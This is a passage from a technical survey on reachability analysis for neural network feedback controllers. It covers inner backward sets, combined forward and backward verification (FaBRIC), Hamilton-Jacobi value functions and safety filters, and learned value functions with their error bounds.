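Akinwande and colleagues start from the outer box that DRiPy computes and look for a large box inside it that is certain to reach the goal. They accept a candidate only if a forward check, which encloses all the states the system can reach from the candidate, confirms that the enclosure lies within the goal. The search for candidates can rely on samples and guesswork because the forward check alone proves that an accepted box reaches the goal. Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to search.

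**SHARP** shrinks each side of the outer box by its own factor, keeping the centre fixed. Akinwande and colleagues had used a single factor for all sides in their shorter paper from January 2026. SHARP looks for the best factors with golden-section search, which usually needs fewer trials than repeated halving, but every trial requires a forward check. SHARP would fail on the steep cart because every box it tries contains the position 1.

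**CRISP** spreads samples evenly over the outer box and keeps those whose possible successors all lie in the goal. It then fits the largest box it can inside the convex hull of the kept samples. The new box can have a different centre, but the hull covers any gap in the true set. For the steep cart, the kept samples stretch from about −0.5 to 2.5, so the candidate box contains the gap and fails the check.

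**CLEAN** uses the bad samples instead and fits the largest box that contains none of them. For the steep cart, it would return one of the two intervals. This requires solving a MILP with binary variables for every bad sample. The box can also extend slightly past the true set, as far as the nearest bad sample, and then fail the forward check.

When a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails, the program uses it as the new outer box and samples again, for up to ten rounds. To avoid wasting forward checks, it can first sample the candidate and shrink it until no bad samples remain.

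In the published tests, "largest" means the largest sum of side lengths, because maximising the volume takes more computation. This can favour thin boxes. For example, a 3 by 0.1 box counts as larger than a 1.5 by 1.5 box, although the second has 7.5 times the area.

### How the methods compare

Akinwande and colleagues computed inner sets five steps back from the goal for the three systems they had used to test DRiPy. They reimplemented BURNS from its description in the paper. The ranges cover three controllers of different sizes.

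| System | Method | Time (s) | Volume of the inner set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | BURNS | 33–66 | 0.00047–0.00064 |
| TORA | SHARP | 7–11 | 0.00002–0.00008 |
| TORA | CRISP | 9–14 | 0.00038 |
| TORA | CLEAN | 7–10 | 0.000002 |
| Unicycle | BURNS | 606–1,524 | no usable set |
| Unicycle | SHARP | 126–219 | 0.006 |
| Unicycle | CRISP | 117–191 | 0.009–0.034 |
| Unicycle | CLEAN | 36–73 | 0.015–0.017 |
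| Attitude control | BURNS | 558 for the smallest controller | no usable set |
| Attitude control | SHARP | 17,834–18,528 | 0.00013 |
| Attitude control | CRISP | 5,297–5,724 | 0.00067–0.00069 |
| Attitude control | CLEAN | 13,455–14,280 | 0.00041–0.00045 |

On TORA, the BURNS sets were 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, though the paper's text gives the figure as nearly twice the largest of the other methods' sets. BURNS took about four times as long as CRISP. In the six cases on the other two systems, BURNS never produced a set with a volume above zero, while all three new methods always did. CRISP gave the largest set in five of these cases, and CLEAN did in the remaining one, the unicycle with the largest controller.

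BURNS failed on attitude control largely because it could not find enough states that reach the goal. It samples the whole six-dimensional operating domain, where even 50 million samples average only one per 0.012 units of volume, about 17 times the volume of CRISP's set. CRISP and CLEAN avoid this problem by sampling only the outer box. BURNS could probably do the same, so its failure may be due more to where it samples than to growing balls.

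The limit of 600 seconds per solver call may explain the result for BURNS on the unicycle. With the smallest controller, the run took 606 seconds, which suggests the solver ran out of time before it could rule out failures at any distance. Akinwande and colleagues also report the best of ten attempts for BURNS. If each attempt produced a single ball, the comparison leaves out the union of balls that gave BURNS its high coverage on the ground robot.

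All of the sets are much smaller than their goals. TORA's goal has a volume of 0.16, and the largest BURNS set is 0.4% of that size. The best set for the unicycle is about 3% of the size of its goal, and the best for attitude control is about 0.07%. The true backward sets may also be small, but the comparison includes no estimate of them.

Akinwande and colleagues also remark that the sets from BURNS are not certified, only assumed to be valid by construction. However, Sidrane and Tumova prove that the sets are valid. If the solver has found the nearest possible failure, no state inside the ball can miss the goal, and a forward check would establish the same fact. BURNS lacks a second computation that might catch a programming mistake. Such a check would offer only limited protection if it used the same solver and the same enclosure of the plant.

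The proof depends on the true minimum distance. If the solver stops early, there may be a nearer failure than the nearest one it has found, so the program must use the solver's proven lower bound on the distance as the radius. Akinwande and colleagues say that all their results use such bounds.

### Preimages of the network alone

*PREMAP*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), computes inner and outer approximations of a preimage for a ReLU network considered on its own, without a control loop. The preimage is the set of inputs in a given box for which the network's outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. Bound propagation, as in CROWN, replaces each inequality with a stricter one that is linear in the network's input. The inputs in the box that satisfy all the stricter inequalities form a polytope inside the preimage.

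One polytope usually covers little of the preimage, so PREMAP splits the input region and repeats the computation on each part. It can divide the range of an input variable or cut along the boundary where a neuron switches on. It also adjusts the linear lower bounds on the undecided ReLUs to make the polytopes larger. The resulting union of non-overlapping polytopes can approximate a curved or disconnected preimage, and the program can stop at any time with a valid answer.

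Because the polytopes do not overlap, their volumes can be added. In one example, a network decides which of four parking lots a position belongs to. If the polytopes for the first lot cover 90% of its area, the network provably gives the right answer for at least 90% of the positions there.

The control inputs that reach the goal depend on the state, so computing a preimage of the controller alone does not give a backprojection set. To reach the charging pad, a cart at 0 needs an input of at least 0.5, while a cart at 2 needs one of −0.5 or less. The program therefore has to analyse a network that outputs the next state instead of the control input. For a linear plant, this network can be built by adding to the controller one linear layer and a few neurons that carry the state through the hidden layers. On a bounded region, these neurons can be kept active for every state, so they add no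 error.

If the plant is nonlinear, the program must also bound the plant's dynamics. To go back several steps, it can chain copies of the loop, as INVPROP does, or use each polytope as the goal for the next step. The second method increases the number of polytopes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that PREMAP performs competitively on neural controllers with INVPROP, which computes only outer approximations.

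### Training a controller from backward sets

Inner sets can also help design a controller. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computes them for nonlinear plants by writing a ReLU network as a finite union of constrained zonotopes, then uses the sets to optimise a sequence of control inputs that reaches the goal.

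In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) compute the backward reachable sets before training a network. They plan a path to the goal and surround it with zonotopes. From every state in one zonotope, some admissible input takes the system into the next, whatever the disturbance. They then train a network to steer the system from each zonotope towards the centre of the next.

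The guarantee does not apply to the trained network, which may not choose a suitable input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider existing verification tools too limited for such long paths and use a statistical test instead. For a simple car model with three state variables, they simulated 1,000 runs from each of three starting zonotopes, and every run reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that a further run will succeed, provided that its start and disturbances come from the same distribution. Such a test can miss rare failures. A controller that fails once in 2,000 runs would still have about a 60% chance of succeeding in all 1,000 runs.

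## Meeting in the middle with forward and backward sets

A program can compute sets forward from the initial set for F steps and backward from the target for B steps, where F + B equals the horizon N, and compare the results at step F. It then doesn't have to compute backward sets all the way to the initial set. Akinwande and colleagues proposed this for neural feedback loops in their shorter paper of January 2026, then tested it in their longer paper on FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification).

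### The two rules

Let R̂ₜ be an outer approximation of the forward set Rₜ, with R̂₀ = X₀. Let Oₖ be an outer approximation of may_k(T), the states that may be in the unsafe set T after k steps, with O₀ = T. No trajectory from X₀ enters T within N steps if

- R̂ₜ misses T for every t from 0 to F, and
- R̂_F misses the union of O₀, O₁, …, O_B.

To prove this, suppose some trajectory from X₀ is in T at step t. If t is at most F, its state at that step lies in both R̂ₜ and T, which contradicts the first condition. If t is between F + 1 and N, its state at step F lies in R̂_F and is t − F steps away from T, so it also lies in O_{t−F}. This contradicts the second condition.

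The first cart, with π(x) = 1 − ½ ReLU(x), shows why the union is necessary. Its damaged stretch is [0.5, 1.5], and its exact backward sets for one and two steps are [−0.5, 1] and [−1.5, 0]. With F = B = 2, a cart that starts in [−1.9, −1.6] is in [0.1, 0.4] after two steps. This interval misses the two-step backward set but overlaps the one-step set. The cart is on the damaged stretch at step 3 and has left it by step 4, so a program that compared only the two-step set would approve an unsafe start. A start in [−4, −3.6] passes the full test, because after two steps the cart is in [−2, −1.6], to the left of all three backward sets.

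The outer sets cover dangerous states only within the operating region, so the proof also needs the trajectory to stay in that region from step F onward. A purely backward check needs this for the whole horizon. The unicycle benchmark, whose initial speed of about 1.5 is outside its stated domain, is therefore less of a problem here if the car has slowed to within the domain's limits by step F. The program can check this on R̂_F.

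For a goal set G, let I_B be an inner approximation of must_B(G), the set of states that are certain to be in G after B steps. If R̂_F lies inside I_B, every trajectory from X₀ is in G at step N. This is because the state at step F lies in R̂_F, and therefore in must_B(G), so it is in G B steps later whatever the disturbance. Suppose the cart's stretch is a charging pad. A cart that starts in [−3.4, −2.2] is in [−1.4, −0.2] after two steps. This interval lies inside [−1.5, 0], so the cart is on the pad at step 4.

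This rule can fail for a system that reaches the goal early and leaves again. A program can catch some of these cases by also comparing R̂_F with the inner sets for fewer than B steps.

### How splitting the horizon limits error

Every split gives the same answer to the avoidance question when the sets are exact, but with approximate sets, a split can succeed where purely forward and purely backward analysis both fail. Suppose the closed loop rotates every state in the relevant part of the state space by 45 degrees counterclockwise around the origin at each step. If a program encloses each rotated square in an axis-aligned box, the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step, so they double every two steps although the true set never grows.

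The initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−11, −9], and the unsafe set is the square [3.5, 5.5] × [9, 11]. After four steps, the true reachable set is [−1, 1] × [9, 11], which is 2.5 units away from the unsafe set. The table shows the program's results at the meeting time.

| Forward and backward steps | Forward box | Backward box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | [−4, 4] × [6, 14] | [3.5, 5.5] × [9, 11] | overlap |
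| 0 and 4 | [−1, 1] × [−11, −9] | [−8.5, −0.5] × [−14, −6] | overlap |
| 2 and 2 | [8, 12] × [−2, 2] | [8, 12] × [−6.5, −2.5] | no overlap |

The other comparisons required by the avoidance rule also succeed for the even split, so it proves safety.

More generally, suppose each step in either direction widens a box by a factor of g. If the initial set has width a and the unsafe set has width b, then after F forward steps and B backward steps the boxes have widths a·g^F and b·g^B. For a fixed total number of steps, the sum of these widths is smallest when they are about equal. If the initial set is much smaller than the unsafe set, the best split therefore has more forward steps than backward ones.

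The advantage depends on how error arises. On the part of the track where the cart moves exactly one unit per step, an enclosure that adds 0.1 to each end at every step adds 0.4 to each end over four steps, however the program divides them. A symbolic computation would also remove the error in the turning example, though it would take more computation.

### FaBRIC against forward analysis alone

FaBRIC uses DRiPy for the outer backward sets, CRISP for the inner ones, and a forward method that the same group had published in 2025. Akinwande and colleagues compared it with that forward method alone on the three systems from their earlier tests. They divided the horizons as follows:

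| System | Horizon | Forward steps | Backward steps | Grouping of the forward steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10, 5 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 47 | 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 7 |
| Attitude control | 10 | 8 | 2 | not specified |

The forward part combines concrete and symbolic steps, and each group is a separate run. The backward part is entirely symbolic.

A single forward run is enough to check both the reach and the avoid property. The combined method needs two runs, because the reach property requires inner backward sets and the avoid property requires outer ones. All times below are in seconds, and the last column adds the times of the two runs.

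| System and controller | Forward only, both properties | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
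| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On TORA, the backward computation takes more time than it saves, and checking both properties takes about eight times as long as forward analysis. On the unicycle, FaBRIC is 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for a single property and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for both. On attitude control, it is about 1.7 times faster for avoidance but 20% to 48% slower for reaching, and it takes about twice as long for both.

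Adding the times slightly overstates the time FaBRIC needs for both checks, because its two runs repeat the same forward steps. A program could avoid this repetition by storing the forward sets. This would increase the advantage on the unicycle, but FaBRIC would still be slower than forward analysis on attitude control and TORA, where the reach run alone takes longer. For the aircraft, FaBRIC saves time only if avoidance is the only property that matters.

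Part of the speed-up on the unicycle may come from shorter symbolic runs and not from working backward. The paper gives the grouping of steps only for FaBRIC. For the large controller, 47 forward steps took less than 385 seconds, the time for the whole reach run. If the forward-only run had grouped its steps in the same way, its last three steps would have taken more than 2,500 seconds, over 85% of its total. A forward-only run with a final group of seven steps and another of three would settle whether shorter runs contributed to the speed-up.

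### The price of a backward step

Akinwande and colleagues expect a backward step to take more computation than a forward one because the backward problem contains the forward problem. Both mixed-integer programs encode the plant and the network. The forward program restricts the current state to a known, often small box, while the backward program initially allows it anywhere in the operating domain and requires the next state to lie in the target. For the unicycle, the initial box has a volume of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the domain has one of about 7,200. Over a larger region, more neurons can switch on or off, and the enclosure of the plant is looser.

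DRiPy's refinement shrinks the region but takes more computation. A concrete forward step in n dimensions requires solving 2n mixed-integer programs, and DRiPy solves that many in each round. Checking the reach property takes still more computation because it also needs an inner box. Each further backward step can shrink the inner set, which makes it harder for the forward set to fit inside.

The split between forward and backward steps can therefore determine whether the method is worth using. For the small unicycle controller, DRiPy took 1,898 seconds in the earlier test to compute a five-step backward set, longer than the entire forward-only check. With three backward steps, the whole avoid run took 292 seconds.

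Akinwande and colleagues chose the splits by hand, always with at least three quarters of the steps forward, and left automatic selection to future work. Automatic selection is hard because the amount of computation a step needs depends on sets the program has not yet computed.

Engineers who verify digital circuits met the same difficulty earlier. In *Invariant Checking Combining Forward and Backward Traversal*, Stangier and Sidle (2004) note that it is unclear in advance which direction will be easier to compute or finish in fewer steps. Their program interleaves the two as it runs. It stores sets of circuit states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of logic formulas, and it was the first program of this kind to finish every problem in a standard benchmark suite. A similar program could work for neural feedback loops by extending whichever side had recently taken less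 computation, since both rules require only that the steps add up to N.

### Using each direction to narrow the other

FaBRIC computes its forward and backward sets independently and compares them only at the end, but such sets can also be used to narrow each other during the computation. If a trajectory from X₀ is in T at step N, its state at step i lies in both R̂ᵢ and O_{N−i}. A search for such a trajectory can therefore be limited to the intersection of these two sets, and if the intersection is empty at any step, no such trajectory exists.

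In *Intertwined Forward-Backward Reachability Analysis Using Interpolants*, Vizel, Grumberg and Shoham (2013) built a circuit-verification algorithm on this observation. Its basic step is to check with a logic solver whether any single transition leads from a forward set to a backward set. If the solver proves that none does, the proof yields two new sets. One contains every successor of the forward set and does not overlap the backward set, and the other contains every predecessor of the backward set and does not overlap the forward set. The algorithm uses them to tighten both sequences, then extends the improvement to the neighbouring sets.

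If any two neighbouring sets in the chain have no transition between them, there is no unsafe path of that length. If every neighbouring pair has one, the algorithm has to follow several transitions at once to find out whether they form a real path. This corresponds to replacing concrete steps with a symbolic computation, and the algorithm does it only when the less demanding pairwise checks can't rule out a path. Because a circuit has finitely many states, the algorithm always ends with either a real failure or a proof for every horizon. In many tests on industrial designs and competition problems, it outperformed two leading forward algorithms.

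One of those forward algorithms, known as IC3 or PDR, was later paired with a backward version, Reverse PDR. Seufert and Scholl, in *Combining PDR and Reverse PDR for Hardware Model Checking*, cite an exponential gap in complexity between the two directions as a reason to combine them. In their later algorithm, *fbPDR*, when the backward run shows that no initial state reaches a certain set within i steps, the forward run removes that set's states from its own sets for up to i steps. This exchange is sound, but it can make a common shortcut for detecting a complete proof unreliable. The shortcut assumes that the forward run derived each fact from its previous set, but some facts now come from the backward run. Without a correction, the program could stop too early and declare an unsafe circuit safe.

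Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study neural feedback loops with linear plants in *Verifying neural network controlled systems by combining forward and backward reachability analysis*. They use both forward and backward sets to shrink the domains over which the analysis has to hold, whereas DRIP uses only backward sets.

For the relaxed cart, the forward information exposes a false alarm. With network bounds that hold from −2 to 4, the cart's one-step outer set is [−0.5, 1.75]. The starting interval [1.6, 2.4] overlaps this set between 1.6 and 1.75, which raises an alarm. On the overlap alone, the network is linear and its bounds are exact, so the next position lies between 1.8 and 1.875 and the cart misses the damaged stretch.

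Methods such as BReach-LP also compute forward bounds inside a backward step, but these bounds cover only the network's response at a single time step, and Rober and colleagues compute them without the initial set. Zhang and Xu also don't use the initial set when they build their set of state pairs for recurrent networks. Keeping the pairs that start in X₀ gives the forward set, and keeping those that end in T gives the backward set.

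An engineer can reuse FaBRIC's backward sets with other initial sets, but not backward sets narrowed with forward information. In the cart example, narrowing leaves the backward set empty. This is correct for starts in [1.6, 2.4], but it would wrongly imply that a cart starting at 0 is safe.

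## Backward tubes from Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

The methods so far work in discrete time and store backward sets as boxes, polytopes or zonotopes. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works in continuous time and assigns each state a number that measures how close the system will come to the unsafe set. The backward tube is the set of states where this number is zero or less, so it can have any shape.

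### The value function

The plant is now a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), with control input u and disturbance d. The unsafe set T is the set of states x where a function g(x) is at most zero. A common choice for g is the distance to the boundary of T, counted as negative inside T. A trajectory enters T within τ seconds exactly when the minimum of g along it over that time is at most zero.

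The value V(x, τ) is that lowest level when the control input keeps it as high as possible and the disturbance pushes it as low as possible:

V(x, τ) = inf over disturbance strategies, sup over u, of min g(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ

The tube is the set of states with V(x, τ) ≤ 0. A disturbance strategy may react to the control input up to the present moment but not to future inputs. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives the disturbance this advantage because overestimating the tube is safer than underestimating it.

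According to *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026), the tube and the value function match under two conditions that earlier theorems often left out. The unsafe set must include its boundary, and the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. Suppose a disturbance can push a vehicle left or right at full strength but cannot stop pushing, and the unsafe set is a single point. By switching direction quickly, the disturbance can bring the vehicle arbitrarily close to the point, so the value is zero, yet the control can always make the vehicle miss. The mismatch affects only states where the value is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues don't consider it an immediate worry for practitioners.

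### From dynamic programming to an equation

Dynamic programming splits the next τ seconds into a short interval of length δ and the rest. The lowest level of g occurs either in the short interval, where g is close to g(x), or later:

V(x, τ) ≈ min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(x + δf(x, u, d), τ − δ) }

Where V is smooth, the second term is approximately

V(x, τ) + δ[H(x, ∇V) − ∂V/∂τ], with H(x, p) = max_u min_d p·f(x, u, d)

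Here ∇V lists the slopes of V in each state variable. H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through the motion of the state, when both inputs are chosen optimally. Subtracting V(x, τ) from both sides shows that the smaller of g − V and δ(H − ∂V/∂τ) must be zero. Reversing the signs and dropping the positive factor δ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

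max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g(x) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x)

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first term the differential branch and the second the obstacle branch. V can never exceed g, because the present state is part of the trajectory. Where V is below g, the most dangerous moment lies ahead and the differential branch is zero. Where the present moment is the most dangerous, V equals g and the obstacle branch is zero.

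V can have kinks where its slopes do not exist, so the equation needs a generalised solution, called a viscosity solution. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proves that the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution, even if the target moves and the system must avoid moving obstacles.

When the plant and unsafe set do not change over time, Mitchell and colleagues use the form ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}. Taking the minimum with zero amounts to letting the disturbance freeze the system, so the result is a tube, not just the backward set for the final time.

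### Braking before a wall

Let z be a vehicle's distance from a wall and v its speed towards the wall. The control input changes the speed by at most one unit per second, and there is no disturbance:

dz/dt = −v, dv/dt = u, −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

The unsafe set is z ≤ 0, so g = z. Full braking stops the vehicle after v seconds and v²/2 units of distance, which gives

- V = z if v ≤ 0 (the vehicle is standing still or moving away)
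- V = z − v²/2 if 0 < v ≤ τ (it can stop within the horizon)
- V = z − vτ + τ²/2 if v > τ (it is still moving when the time runs out)

In the second case, V has slope 1 in z and −v in v, so H is the maximum of −v − vu over u. This maximum is zero, reached at full braking, u = −1. Since V does not depend on τ, ∂V/∂τ is also zero, so the differential branch is zero, as it should be. The obstacle branch is −v²/2, which is negative.

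At distance 5 and speed 2, the value over four seconds is 3, so the vehicle can stop three units from the wall. At the same speed and a distance of 2 or less, the vehicle is in the tube, and no controller can keep it from reaching the wall.

### Free control and fixed control

That tube assumes the best possible braking. Now let a network with one neuron choose the input:

π(z, v) = −¼ ReLU(v)

Its output respects the control limits for speeds up to 4, but it brakes gently. The vehicle travels 4v(1 − e^(−τ/4)) units in τ seconds, so for positive speeds its value is

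V_π = z − 4v(1 − e^(−τ/4))

From distance 5 and speed 2, the network drives the vehicle into the wall after 3.9 seconds. This state is still outside the first tube, because a different controller could keep the vehicle safe from there.

For a fixed network, the maximisation over u drops out of the Hamiltonian:

H_π(x, p) = min_d p·f(x, π(x), d)

The resulting tube contains the states from which this network fails to keep the vehicle out of the target. Minimising over u as well gives a third tube. Bansal and colleagues recommend this minimisation to determine whether some input leads to the target. The table gives the greatest distance at which a vehicle with speed 2 is in each four-second tube.

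| Control input | Hamiltonian | Greatest distance in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | max_u min_d | 2 |
| The network's | min_d, with u = π(x) | 5.06 |
| Worst possible | min_u min_d | 16 |

The tubes are nested in the same order as the forced, actual and possible states in discrete time. From a start inside the free-control tube, every controller fails, including the network, under the worst disturbance the model allows. Only the second and third tubes can be used to certify the network, and the third usually produces far more false alarms.

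The second tube can be computed on a grid by evaluating the network at each grid point, without inverting or relaxing it, so the network can use any activation function. However, the equation assumes that the controller updates continuously, so the result may not hold for a sampled controller.

### Overriding a controller

The free-control tube is useful for building a safety filter, which lets a controller act until its next input would make safety impossible to guarantee. In discrete time, the filter accepts a proposed input u if

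min_d V(f(x, u, d)) > 0

and otherwise applies the input that maximises this quantity. V is usually the value function after it has stopped changing with τ, so the protection has no time limit.

In the wall example, the vehicle starts at distance 5 with speed 2, and the filter leaves the gentle network in control until the vehicle is about 0.35 units from the wall and moving at 0.84. Full braking that starts just before that point stops the vehicle short of the wall. The guarantee applies to the network and filter together and depends on an accurate model and a known state.

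Mitchell's slides *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability* (2008) show an early version of such a filter. One aircraft tries to turn east while another steers towards it, and the filter changes the first aircraft's input whenever the second would otherwise enter the first's tube. A filter can also be used with a controller that is still learning. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that ran a reinforcement learning algorithm without crashing, although its filter modelled it as a simple point mass.

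The state estimate may come from a neural network that an attacker can fool. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates a taxiing aircraft whose network estimates its position from camera images. Without a safety filter, small malicious changes to the images drove the aircraft off the runway. The filter bounds the set of states consistent with the altered image, then accepts a control input only if it is safe for every state in that set. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each calculation took about 0.03 seconds of a 0.1-second time step. The safety proof also requires the set of possible states to be small enough, which the system can check only while it is running.

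The same tube can trigger a warning instead of an override. Mitchell and colleagues treated one aircraft as pursuer and the other as evader, then checked about 1,600 cases from air traffic records in northern California and Nevada. The method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Few systems have a formula for V, so programs usually compute it at the points of a grid. They start with V = g and repeatedly increase τ by a small amount. With one state variable, a simple update is

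V_new = V + Δτ[H(x, (D⁻ + D⁺)/2) + ½α(D⁺ − D⁻)]

followed by replacing V_new with g(x) wherever g(x) is lower. D⁻ and D⁺ are the slopes towards the left and right neighbours. The last term smooths V to keep the computation stable, and α must be at least as large as the fastest speed at which information moves through the grid. (Fisac and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, which would amplify ripples instead of damping them.)

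The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables, 10¹² for six and 10²⁰ for ten. Halving the spacing doubles the points along every axis and also halves the time step, so the work grows 16-fold for three variables and 2,048-fold for ten.

Faster hardware has made small problems quick to solve. Mitchell's 2008 slides report a solution time of 20 minutes for a three-dimensional aircraft problem. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard version of it in 9 milliseconds on one graphics processor, fast enough to recompute the tube while a robot moves. The table extrapolates from their four-dimensional timing to larger systems, assuming the same time per grid point.

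| State variables | Grid points (51 per variable) | Memory for one copy of V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132,651 | 0.5 MB | 9 ms, measured |
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB | 0.22 s, measured |
| 6 | 18 billion | 70 GB | about 10 minutes |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 480 million GB | about 120 years |

These estimates are optimistic, since each point takes more work in higher dimensions. Weekly and Bayen themselves recommend other methods above four dimensions.

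One such method splits the plant into smaller subsystems. Bansal and colleagues report tubes computed this way for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. But a network that takes all ten variables as input makes every subsystem depend on all the others, so a split that works when the control can be chosen freely may not work for the network's own tube. A program can still remove a variable by treating it as a disturbance. In Mitchell's aircraft problem, doing this with the relative heading cut the computation time from 20 minutes to 40 seconds but made the tube larger. Neural approximations of V avoid the grid but need their own error bounds.

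### Why the computed tube is not an outer bound

The equation describes the tube exactly, but solving it on a grid introduces errors, and Mitchell and colleagues state that these can overestimate or underestimate the tube. They designed their program to compute the tube as accurately as possible, without guaranteeing that the result contains the true tube.

The smoothing term in the simple update can cause a dangerous error because it lowers V at peaks and raises it at the bottoms of valleys. When a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, V is the larger of the values for the two sides, so it has a sharp valley in front of the obstacle's centre. Smoothing raises V there, which can make a state appear safe when a collision is unavoidable. Most current solvers estimate slopes with more accurate formulas, but these also lose accuracy at kinks.

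The errors are often small. In the three-dimensional aircraft problem, which has a known solution, Mitchell and colleagues found a maximum error of about one grid cell and an average below 3% of a cell. Fisac and colleagues found a maximum of about half a cell in two dimensions. Such tests require a known solution. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to predict how fine a grid needs to be.

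Weekly and Bayen describe their tubes as certified, but they checked them mainly against another solver that uses nearly the same scheme. In four dimensions, their tube was about 7% smaller than the other solver's under default settings. The difference came mostly from the amount of smoothing and the treatment of the grid's edges, and it nearly vanished once they matched both. This agreement is good evidence that the code is correct, but both tubes could still be too small. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

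An engineer can add a margin by counting every state with V ≤ m as unsafe, but this proves safety only if m is at least as large as the solver's greatest error. Viability algorithms, which Mitchell also describes, build in a margin by enlarging the set of possible successors to cover the gaps between grid points, so the result contains the true tube. However, they locate the tube's boundary only to the nearest grid cell and don't provide the values outside it that a safety filter would need to choose an input before the system reaches the tube.

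## Learning the value function and bounding its error

A neural network can store a value function without a grid, which makes it possible to approximate tubes for systems with ten or more state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains such a network, V_θ, to estimate V(x, τ) from a state x and the remaining time τ. The gradient of V_θ defines a controller for the vehicle that always picks the input that raises V_θ fastest, but V_θ is not itself the controller.

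### Training on the equation

Correct values for a ten-variable system are too hard to compute for use as training examples, so Bansal and Tomlin train the network on the variational inequality itself. At randomly sampled points, they minimise the sum of two terms:

|V_θ(x, 0) − g(x)|

λ · |max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_θ), V_θ − g(x)}|

The expression inside the second pair of bars is the residual, which is zero for the true value function wherever that function is smooth. The weight λ balances the two terms. The first term is necessary because wrong functions can also have a residual of zero. For example, a constant below every value of g satisfies the equation everywhere and labels every state unsafe.

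Training starts at τ = 0, where the correct values are known, and gradually extends to longer times. The network has three layers of 512 neurons with sine activations. The loss depends on the network's gradient, and a ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece, so ReLU networks represent a curved value function poorly. In a test with a known solution, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks had errors about ten times larger than the sine network's.

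On the three-variable aircraft problem from the last section, training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and the learned tube misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Describing the same two aircraft by their separate positions and headings requires six variables, but training took only an hour longer and the accuracy was similar. Bansal and Tomlin explain that the training effort depends on how complicated the value function is, and that this had not changed.

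They also solved a nine-variable problem with three vehicles in 20 hours. From some states, one vehicle, the pursuer, can force the other two to collide with each other, and analyzing each pair of vehicles separately misses some of these states. A problem with two cars passing a stranded one took 25 hours, and its ten variables are far too many for a grid solver.

### How a small average residual can hide a crash

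Suppose a vehicle approaches an endless wall at unit speed and cannot slow down. It can only slide sideways, at up to unit speed. If z is its distance from the wall, the true value is V = z − τ, because sliding does not help. Now let s be its sideways position and consider

W = z − min(τ, |s|)

The function W equals z at τ = 0, as it should. Both H and ∂W/∂τ are 0 where |s| < τ and −1 where |s| > τ, so the residual is zero except at the kinks, where the derivatives do not exist. Yet for a vehicle at s = 0, half a unit from the wall with one second remaining, W is 0.5 and the true value is −0.5, so W labels as safe a vehicle that is certain to crash.

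A sine network has no kinks, but it can round off the peak of W at s = 0. The residual reaches 1 inside the rounded strip. If the strip is 0.001 wide and the sampled region is two units wide, the strip adds at most 0.0005 to the average residual, but the error at the peak is still almost one unit.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that such errors always have the same sign. Without a disturbance, any Lipschitz function (one with bounded slopes) that has the right values at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies on or above V. Trained networks also have ordinary fitting errors, which can have either sign. In tests by Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's value was too high in about a third of states on the three-variable aircraft problem and about half on the six-variable version.

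### Correcting the tube with simulations

One remedy is to leave the network as it is and raise the level that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this with scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with one on random samples:

1. Sample N states that the network labels safe.
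2. Simulate the system from each one, using the controller defined by V_θ.
3. If any simulation enters the unsafe set, raise the level to the highest V_θ among the failed starts and sample again above it.
4. Stop when a whole batch has no failures.

For a permitted unsafe fraction ε and a risk β that the samples are misleading, the required batch size is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

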